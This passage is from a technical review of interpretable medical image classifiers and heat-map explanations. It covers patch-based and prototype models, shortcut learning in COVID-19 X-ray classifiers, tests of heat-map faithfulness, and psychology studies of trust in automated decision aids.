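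*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the same two tasks by tracing concept predictions back to the pixels, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from post-hoc methods, which can themselves misrepresent how a network works. There is a simpler reason to expect this problem with the birds, which is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, even when the relevant part was hidden. A network that learns to predict "white throat" for a bird facing away can't be using the throat. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) therefore limited its user study, which used two species of sparrow, to photographs that clearly showed all the relevant body parts.

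ProtoPNet's similarity score has a related problem. It measures distance between lists of numbers, and nothing in the network's training makes that distance match what people find similar. A user who sees two matching wings may assume that the stripe matters when the network is responding to the colour. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes measuring how much each prototype's score depends on hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation. This helps, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a network that was meant to make one unnecessary. The displayed patch can also mislead, because a single grid cell in a deep network can depend on a much larger area of the image than its own square.

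In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people, using nearly 1,000 participants and four methods, including ProtoPNet. The explanations made participants inclined to believe the network's predictions, even when they were wrong. Explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar for participants to tell which predictions were right. Participants' judgments of which patches looked alike also differed from the prototype networks' similarity scores. So even when a network computes its output from its explanation, as ProtoPNet does, users may not know when to trust it.

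### Mammograms and the difference between left and right

Medical images allow a more direct test of the trade-off. Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues suspected that much of its success came from detecting differences between the two breasts. In *AsymMirai* (2024), they kept Mirai's feature-extraction layers and replaced the rest with a simple comparison of matching areas on the left and right. The area with the largest difference determines the risk score, so a radiologist can examine that area.

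On 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, and Mirai had 0.84. For cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. At one year, given a random pair of patients, one who develops cancer and one who doesn't, AsymMirai ranks their risk in the wrong order 21% of the time and Mirai 16% of the time, so AsymMirai makes about 30% more ranking errors.

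AsymMirai also doesn't fully explain Mirai. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai's scores account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's. Asymmetry seems to be a large part of what Mirai uses, but the rest improves its predictions and is still unexplained.

### Letting patches of an X-ray vote

The smallest gaps come from networks that classify an image piece by piece. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides each chest X-ray into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The same network scores each patch separately, and the model averages the 64 scores for each finding. For example, if an image had only four patches, with scores of 4, 0, −1 and −1 for fluid around the lungs, the average would be 0.5, which a standard formula converts to an output of 0.62. The scores show that the first patch raised the output and the last two lowered it slightly.

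The team trained the model on 223,414 X-rays from the CheXpert collection and tested it on 668 others. They compared it with the same underlying network applied to the whole image, and later repeated the experiment with a second network. The table covers the 10 findings for which radiologists had also outlined the affected area.

| Underlying network | Labels | AUC, patches | AUC, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
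| EfficientNetV2-S | 10 findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | all 14 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 10 findings | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | all 14 | 0.898 | 0.899 |

This is about the best evidence that models for medical images can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy, because the two models in each pair differ only in whether information can pass between patches. Some losses don't show up in the averages. At the thresholds the team chose, the EfficientNet patch model found 76.3% of positive cases across all 14 labels, compared with 79.8% for the whole-image model, although the patch model raised slightly fewer false alarms.

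The patch scores can also reveal when the model relies on a shortcut. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the highest-scoring patches lay along a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition.

Wienholt and colleagues then trained ProtoPNet on the same X-rays, and it did about as well as chance, with an average AUC of 0.502. PIP-Net, a later prototype design, gave usable output for only two of the 14 labels. The team suggests that ProtoPNet's failure is partly due to its training objective, which pushes the patches of one class away from the prototypes of every other class. This works for birds because each bird belongs to one species, but a patient can have both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and the same patch may be evidence for both. However, the team ran both rival designs with default settings, so Rudin's complaint about poorly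 tuned comparison methods applies here too. The result shows that these designs don't transfer to X-rays without further work, but it doesn't rule out adapting them.

Like a heat map, the patch scores show a radiologist where the evidence lies but not what the network responded to there.

### Rearranging a network that is already trained

Hospitals and companies already have trained black boxes, and may not want to start again. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, show that for some of these networks a small rearrangement produces a map of contributions without any retraining. (SoftCAM, an earlier design by the same researchers, also builds the map into the network but has to be retrained.)

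Many image networks end in two steps. They average the features over all positions in the final grid, then multiply the averages by a set of weights *w* to get a score. Djoumessi and Berens reverse the order, scoring each position first and averaging the scores afterwards. If *h*ᵢ is the list of features at position *i* and there are *N* positions, then

*w* · (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ (*w* · *h*ᵢ)

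Suppose two positions have features (4, 0) and (2, 6), and the weights are (1, −0.5). The original network averages the features to (3, 3) and gets a score of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The rearranged one first scores the positions as 4 and −1, then averages those scores to get 1.5. Adding a constant to the score keeps the two results equal, because the average of a constant is the constant. The rearrangement works only because the last step is linear. If the network set negative scores to zero before averaging, the positions would score 4 and 0, which average to 2.

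The rearranged network must therefore make the same predictions as the original, apart from rounding. Djoumessi and Berens applied the method to ResNet-50 networks. These detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 89.9%, and pneumonia in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.988 and an accuracy of 95.3%.

The position scores are identical to a class activation map, an existing kind of heat map that people usually compute after the fact. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, but this map is an exception because it gives each position's exact share of the score. However, it explains only the last and simplest step of the network. Nearly all the computation goes into producing the features *h*ᵢ, and the map does not explain how they are produced.

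The map also doesn't show exactly which pixels mattered. In MedicalPatchNet, a patch's score can depend only on the pixels in that patch, but in a ResNet-50, each position in the final grid can draw on most of the image. On the pneumonia X-rays, only about 12% of the map's activation fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. The map can't show whether the network used evidence outside the boxes or carried evidence from inside them to other positions.

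### Training a black box to point at the right place

Another approach keeps the network's structure but changes its training objective. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) uses Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method, to compute a heat map during training, and penalises the network when the map highlights areas outside the radiologists' boxes. The objective is the label error plus α times the fraction of the map's most highlighted half that lies outside the boxes.

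Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, covering seven chest conditions, eight training objectives and four values of α. In the example they plot in detail, for fluid around the lungs, the extra penalty lowered peak accuracy by about one percentage point. Across all conditions, median accuracy stayed stable as α rose, but mean accuracy fell and the results varied more. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to occur in a minority of networks, and a developer would have to check whether theirs was one of them.

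With a larger α, more of the total highlighting on the maps fell inside the boxes, but the share of the most highlighted half inside the boxes fell, even though the penalty was supposed to increase it. The study didn't test the maps' faithfulness by removing the highlighted areas, so even a clear improvement would have shown only that the maps had become more plausible.

Some recent claims that interpretability *raises* accuracy rest on looser comparisons. In *NEURO-GUARD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), a language model writes code to look for signs of diabetic eye disease, such as small haemorrhages, and a second model grades the disease from what the code finds. The reported accuracy is 84.69%, against 78.4% for a black-box vision transformer. But the lower figure comes from someone else's work, so the two models may differ in much more than interpretability. The more accurate version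 grades the disease with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and is itself hard to interpret. The full system also runs a deep network alongside this model and uses the network's diagnosis whenever the network is at least as confident, so in those cases the diagnosis doesn't come from the readable features.

### Tasks that need the whole image

The MedicalPatchNet team tested patches of different sizes, which helps show where a gap remains. Pneumonia detection suffered most, with an AUC of 0.815 for patches of 64 × 64 pixels and 0.906 for patches of 256 × 256. Larger patches let the network combine information over a wider area, but they leave only four squares in the map, so it can show little more than which quarter of the chest mattered. The trade-off appears here within a single design, although the estimate is shaky because only about 2% of the test images, or around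 14 X-rays, were positive for pneumonia.

The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where a small patch of fur or metal often doesn't show what it belongs to. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of pictures of objects such as cars and dogs, the patch model had an AUC of 0.959 and the whole-image model 0.974 after the same amount of training. Wienholt and colleagues call this gap slightly larger than the one on X-rays, but the patch model detected considerably fewer of the objects (64% against 81%), with almost the same specificity.

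A model that only averages separate patch scores can't detect asymmetry, however good its features are. Suppose a scan has a left half and a right half, the tissue in each can be dense or fatty, and the warning sign is a difference between them. If the model gives dense tissue a score of *d* and fatty tissue a score of *t*, two dense halves average *d*, two fatty halves average *t*, and one of each averages (*d* + *t*)/2, which always lies between the other two. No threshold can flag the mismatched scan without also flagging one of the matched ones. AsymMirai can detect asymmetry because its designers built the left–right comparison into the model.

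The same difficulty affects any finding that depends on how distant parts of an image are related. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, where doctors look for both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in the two lungs. An average can capture this roughly, since both signs raise the score, but very extensive clouding could push the score over the threshold even if the heart is normal.

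It is hard to predict which findings will cause trouble. The team reports no comparable loss for enlarged hearts, even though doctors usually identify them by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, which seems to require the whole image. Perhaps an enlarged heart changes individual patches enough to be detected, for instance by putting a heart border where a patch would otherwise show only lung.

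## COVID-19 chest X-rays and what heat maps miss

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built classifiers in the same way and concluded that most of the classifiers' performance came from shortcuts. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. It used an external test, heat maps, generated images and hand-edited X-rays, so readers can see what each method contributed.

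### Positive and negative images from different sources

Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach in their Dataset I. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team left out unsuitable images, such as side views and X-rays of patients lying on their backs.

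In a dataset like this, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering or cropping of the X-rays, predicts the label. A network can therefore do well just by recognising the source. One family of remedies trains a network to ignore the source, but that can't work here because the network would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

Researchers had already seen a milder version of this problem with pneumonia. In 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reported that networks trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A trivial model that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the new images from the first two systems.

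### What the external test showed

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers using DenseNet-121, a standard network that several published classifiers had used. The classifiers performed very well on held-out images from Dataset I. Dataset II came from the Valencia region of Spain and combined 1,596 positive images from several hospitals with 96,270 negative images from one hospital. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on these images. For an AUC, this presumably means losing half of the margin above chance, for example falling from 0.98 to 0.74.

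The team expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because both of its sources came from the same region. But networks trained on it also did well on held-out images from Dataset II and poorly on Dataset I. The two Spanish collections covered different periods and different sets of hospitals, and these differences may have been enough for the networks to tell them apart.

The team checked several other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler models did no better on the external images. The two datasets may also have defined COVID-19 differently. Published figures probably show patients with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and someone can test positive with clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. In an interview for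 Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a large one.

That left shortcuts as the best explanation, but only by elimination. The external test couldn't show which shortcuts the networks had learned.

### How a program computes a heat map

The team began looking for them with heat maps. The simplest kind uses derivatives, which can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a network's score equals the brightness of one pixel up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 3, the derivative is zero, even though the pixel has raised the score from 0 to 1.

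*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem. It starts from a reference image *x*′, for example a black one, changes it gradually into the real image *x*, and averages the derivative along the way. The importance of pixel *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × the average, for *t* from 0 to 1, of ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the change in brightness gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exactly how much the pixel raised the score.

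The heat map depends on the reference image. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over many references, and chose COVID-negative X-rays from the training data as the references. Their maps therefore show what made an image score differently from a typical negative one.

*Grad-CAM*, the method behind many of the heat maps in medical papers, works on the network's final grid of features instead of the pixels. If *A*ₖᵢ is the value of feature *k* at position *i*, *s* is the score for a label and *N* is the number of positions, Grad-CAM first gives each feature a single weight, which is its average derivative:

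αₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖᵢ

It then adds up the weighted features at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L*ᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖᵢ)

Suppose a COVID-19 classifier has a grid of four positions and two features, one responding to printed letters and the other to clear lung. The derivatives are in brackets.

| Position | Letters | Clear lung | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
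| Top left | 0 (0.6) | 3 (−0.4) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 5 (0.8) | 0 (−0.1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 (0.2) | 2 (−0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0 (0.4) | 0 (−0.1) | 0 | 0 |

The average derivatives are 0.5 for letters and −0.2 for clear lung, so the total at the top right is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the map is brightest there, over the letters. The clear lung at the top left lowered the score, but the map doesn't show this because Grad-CAM discards negative totals. The bottom left gets a faint colour that it arguably shouldn't have, since its own derivatives would give 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.2. A later method, HiResCAM, uses each position's own derivatives and would leave it blank.

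Finally, a program stretches the grid over the image. The grid can be coarse. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses a DenseNet-121 whose grid has 10 × 10 positions for an image of 320 × 320 pixels. The paper notes that the derivative is the same at every position in networks of this type, which average their features and then apply one linear step. In these networks, Grad-CAM therefore equals the positive part of the class activation map that TTE-CAM builds into a network.

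### From suspicious regions to confirmed shortcuts

Some of the heat maps in the COVID-19 study highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears. Others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added to published figures, the image edges, the diaphragm, or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19.

Because heat maps show only locations, the team also trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of disease, but they also often added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The generators learned from the image collections and not from the classifiers, so these changes showed only what a classifier could use. To test whether the classifiers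 did use these features, the team ran the classifiers on the altered X-rays, and they reliably assigned the images to the opposite class.

The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. When the team swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by almost 300. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These experiments show that the shortcuts existed, but because they tested individual images, they don't show how often a marker determined the result.

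The external test showed that the classifiers failed, and it didn't require heat maps. The heat maps suggested which features to edit, and the edits confirmed them. Other evidence could have partly replaced the heat maps here too. When the team averaged all the X-rays in each collection, the differences in markers and borders were visible without any classifier. The researchers had also suspected shortcuts from the start because of how developers had assembled the data, according to their university's Allen School (2021).

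But an external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. The differences in patient positioning also occurred in both datasets. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance reflected real disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained in the external test came from shortcuts. Some of the lost half may also have come from real signs of disease that the networks couldn't recognise in differently processed images.

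Heat maps can sometimes show signs of a problem before any external test. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three published COVID-19 models, all with AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset. Clinicians reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps from that dataset and found that many highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lungs typical of the disease. The models then did much worse on outside images. Reviewing so many maps may have helped. Janizek warned that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

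### Tests with random weights and deleted patches

A heat map is a sound basis for conclusions only if it is faithful to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied the weight-scrambling test, starting at a trained network's last layer and working backwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed, but some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map for a ruined network as for a working one. These maps mostly traced edges in the image, which can look convincing because organs and lesions have edges too.

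Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on two chest X-ray networks, the DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and calculates how much each should draw on the others). They compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after randomising the last layer. The average correlation was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer, so Grad-CAM passed on both. But even a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would produce different noise.

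Deletion tests are more demanding. A program removes patches in order of their importance on the heat map and records the network's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. But an X-ray with black squares looks unlike anything in the training data, and the network may lose confidence for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the networks after deletion and found that several methods did little better than a random ordering, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

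Poolpol and colleagues compared heat map methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. They removed patches in several ways, including attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations without painting over it. The table gives the average confidence as patches were removed, where lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
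|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every method does about as well as a random order with black patches, but the same maps do clearly better than random with attention masking. A developer who tried only black patches could conclude that none of these maps was faithful. This dependence on the method of deletion is more important than how the maps rank. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces influence through the transformer's layers, are well ahead of HiResCAM. HiResCAM was designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, but it does worse here in all three columns. The ranking may not hold for better models, because this classifier was right only 57% of the time on a difficult three-way task.

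### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists' outlines of the visible signs of disease on X-rays from the CheXpert collection. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images for comparison. All seven methods agreed with the outlines less well than the second group did, although Grad-CAM was generally the best of them.

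Chapagai and colleagues used these outlines to check the Grad-CAM maps from their own networks. For 520 findings, they tested whether the map's brightest point lay inside the outline. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it lay inside for 88.8%. The results varied greatly by disease. With DenseNet, the brightest point lay inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images, but for only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in images from Vietnam.

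One objection to scoring heat maps by their agreement with a radiologist is that this measures how plausible a map looks, not how faithfully it shows what the classifier used. If a COVID-19 classifier relied on side markers, a perfectly faithful map would highlight those markers instead of the lung regions a radiologist would pick, and would score close to zero.

A low score can therefore be due to the map or to the network, and comparing two methods on one network helps to tell which. Lago and colleagues did this with a network that looked for lesions in synthetic mammograms, where they knew each lesion's exact position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what changes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the network's features. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the methods, but that doesn't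 prove that Ablation CAM is more faithful. Both methods' maps also changed noticeably with the simulated X-ray dose while the network's accuracy stayed stable, which is a problem for anyone comparing maps from different scanners.

The distinction also matters for claims about newer methods. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) describes a study of collapsed lungs in which maps based on a transformer's attention weights matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM and got higher ratings from physicians. Both results measure plausibility. In the breast MRI deletion test, where lower confidence is better, maps of the last layer's attention did worse than Grad-CAM, with an average confidence of 0.407 against 0.336. But these attention maps are the same for every label, so Poolpol and colleagues made the comparison fairer by averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all the labels. Grad-CAM then scored 0.475,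 worse than the attention maps, so its advantage had depended on label-specific information.

Methods can also disagree about the same network. Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They estimated SHAP values using Expected Gradients. On the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately about how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest, and Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, while LIME was the outlier. At most one of two conflicting maps can fully describe what the network used, and the user has no simple way to tell which.

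### Wrong results with convincing maps

A doctor may not need a perfectly faithful heat map if a strange-looking one is a sign of a likely error. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the concentration is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An even spread would give 1.

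Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect. But the DenseNet maps looked much the same for correct and wrong flags, with median concentrations between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site. When used to rank correct flags above wrong ones at the NIH, concentration had an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.646 for the network's confidence. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector did not raise its AUC by more than about 0.01 at any site.

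In Hanoi, the DenseNet maps carried some information, with an AUC of 0.618. However, adding them made the detector worse, because it had learned from the NIH data that predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, and in Hanoi the opposite was true. Keeping only the most confident half of the flags would reduce the hospital's share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would reduce it only to 50.3%.

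Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm arises because the network has found strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does in a real case. Their measure is rather crude because it ignores where in the chest the heat map points. No radiologists took part, and one might notice details that the measure misses.

The study also shows that an external test needs more than an AUC. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked patients with fluid in the lung tissue fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the threshold the team had chosen on NIH data, it detected 0.8% of these cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. Testing the model on some local X-rays with reliable labels is enough to reveal this drop, without a heat map.

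### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for, and a side marker is easy to recognise once a heat map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the person reading the explanation doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained networks on images with artificial shortcuts, verified that the networks relied on them, and then tested heat maps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training images. None of these methods was effective, and they worked least well when the shortcut was something like a blurred background instead of a visible object. Heat maps could also suggest that a network relied on a shortcut when it didn't.

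Real COVID-19 data contain shortcuts of this kind. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx differ in sharpness and contrast. Sharpness has no particular location, so a network that relies on it may well respond to the fine texture of the lungs. A faithful heat map would then highlight the lungs and falsely reassure a radiologist.

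The researchers found these differences by training detector networks, each sensitive to one property. If a detector can separate positive from negative images, the property is a potential shortcut. This method works for properties without a location, but someone has to think of the property first. For example, the researchers found no sharpness or contrast shortcut in the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. Yet networks trained on those images and negatives from another collection still did poorly on images from other collections.

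Generated images come closer to an open-ended search because a generator can alter anything that distinguishes the two classes. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) argues for this approach because a classifier needs only a minimal set of features, so its heat map leaves out other visible signs of disease. But a person still has to notice what the generator changed and realise that it is medically irrelevant, and a slight sharpening of the whole image would be easy to overlook.

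Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose shifting effort from explaining black boxes to verifying their outputs, with experts checking predictions against real outcomes. They accept that explanation methods can help developers debug a model, which is essentially what DeGrave and colleagues did. Published work often emphasizes explanation over verification. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies and found that most offered explanations such as Grad-CAM, while external testing was limited and inconsistent. One of the studies applied four explanation methods and reported 99% accuracy at detecting COVID-19 on a version of COVIDx, but the review lists only benchmark tests for it.

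## Spotting camouflaged soldiers with an unreliable detector

Even a carefully verified classifier will make some mistakes, and its users will notice some of them. Psychologists studied how people react to such mistakes long before deep networks became the usual way to classify images. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave them advice that was sometimes wrong.

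At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

Whether such an explanation helps therefore depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone would classify 70 slides out of 100 correctly. If an explanation persuades her to follow an aid that is right 90% of the time, she gets 20 more slides right. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, she gets 10 fewer right. An experiment that used only reliable aids would have made the explanation seem to correct misplaced distrust.

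Dzindolet and colleagues called for more valid and reliable questionnaires about trust, which suggests treating the trust results with some caution. The finding on reliance is probably more secure, because it is based on what the students did.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

An earlier experiment by the same group, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), found that people relied on an aid too much more often than too little. The 91 students viewed 226 slides of Fort Sill, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance was more common at all three levels of reliability, with an average probability of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for under-reliance.

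The failure with the higher rate doesn't necessarily cause more errors, though. Suppose a student follows wrong advice with probability 0.27 and rejects correct advice with probability 0.13, regardless of the aid's reliability. She would then make the following numbers of errors per 100 slides.

| Aid's reliability | Errors from following wrong advice | Errors from rejecting correct advice | Total errors | Errors if she always followed the aid |
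|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 9.75 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |

With any aid that is right more than 67.5% of the time, she would get more slides wrong by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. With the best aid, she would get more slides right by always following its advice. These aren't the students' actual scores, since the two probabilities may well have varied with the aid's reliability. Some of the apparent over-reliance may also be students agreeing with the aid by coincidence.

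The two experiments don't have to conflict, because a student who distrusts the aid may still follow it if she trusts her own eyes even less.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See allow for cases like this by treating trust as one step in a sequence. A user's beliefs about an aid shape her trust, which is her attitude towards it. Trust shapes her intention to rely on the aid, and she acts on that intention unless something else intervenes, such as the effort of using the aid.

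Lee and See then define the *calibration* of trust as how closely it matches an aid's capability, and its *resolution* as how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a user rates her trust in three aids that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and the ideal ratings are 60, 75 and 90. If she answers 70, 85 and 100, her resolution is good, but her calibration is poor because she trusts every aid too much. If she answers 74, 75 and 76, her average is right, but her resolution is poor because she rates the three aids almost the same.

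*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user trusts each function according to how well it works. She might believe the soldier detector when it reports a soldier but double-check when it reports none. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as the detector's capability changes. It might fall when the slides move from open grassland to dense woods.

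The students at first overtrusted the poorer aids, then undertrusted the reliable ones after seeing errors. The explanation improved calibration for a reliable aid by correcting that undertrust, but worsened it for an unreliable aid. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad aids alike does not improve resolution.

People can learn to distinguish aids by working with them. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants worked with simulated robot vehicles that searched an office building for signs of danger, and they adjusted their trust and reliance to each aid's actual reliability. But when they worked with a better and a worse aid at the same time, the reliability of one affected how much they trusted and relied on the other, a failure of specificity. Ross also found that, after an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree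 with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error, which counts against the idea that people are always harsher on machines.

Users also differ in how well they notice automation's failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. As an idea for further research, Lee and See suggest that the high scorers, although more trusting, may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a machine performs.

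### Why a reason for errors may not reveal the next one

Lee and See's account also suggests why an explanation might restore trust so effectively. They distinguish three grounds for trusting automation: performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, but basing it on several can make it stable. A student who has only watched the aid perform has little reason to keep trusting it after a mistake. If she also knows something about how it works, she may see the mistake as an expected lapse in a basically sound method.

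This makes her trust more stable whether or not the aid deserves it. The explanation that shadows sometimes look like people is equally true of an aid that is wrong on 5% of slides and one that is wrong on 40%, so she can't use it to tell which one she has and needs a count of the aid's errors instead.

Even if she knew the overall error rate, she wouldn't know which slides to doubt. An explanation can help her decide only if it points to a feature she can see, and that feature is more common when the aid is wrong. Suppose the aid has reported a soldier on 100 slides and was right about 75 of them. If heavy shadow appears in 60 of the 75 correct reports and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, a quarter of the reports on shadowy slides are wrong, the same as for all the reports. An explanation that points to shadow may be true, but looking for shadows wouldn't help her identify the wrong reports.

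Now suppose heavy shadow appears in only 15 of the correct reports but still in 20 of the wrong ones. Then 20 of the 35 reports on shadowy slides are wrong (57%), compared with 5 of the other 65 (8%). She now has good reason to look again at the shadowy slides and accept most of the other reports.

She must also be able to settle the question by looking again. If she can't tell a soldier from a shadow any better than the aid can, she knows which reports are risky but not what to answer. If she can always tell them apart, she hardly needs the aid on those slides. An explanation of errors is most useful when she can easily recognise the risky condition and do something about it, such as taking a closer photograph or asking a colleague.

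The same problem could arise when developers tell lay users about a medical classifier's limitations, since those users may be unable to check whether a limitation applies to a given image.

### Baggage screening and marks of uncertainty

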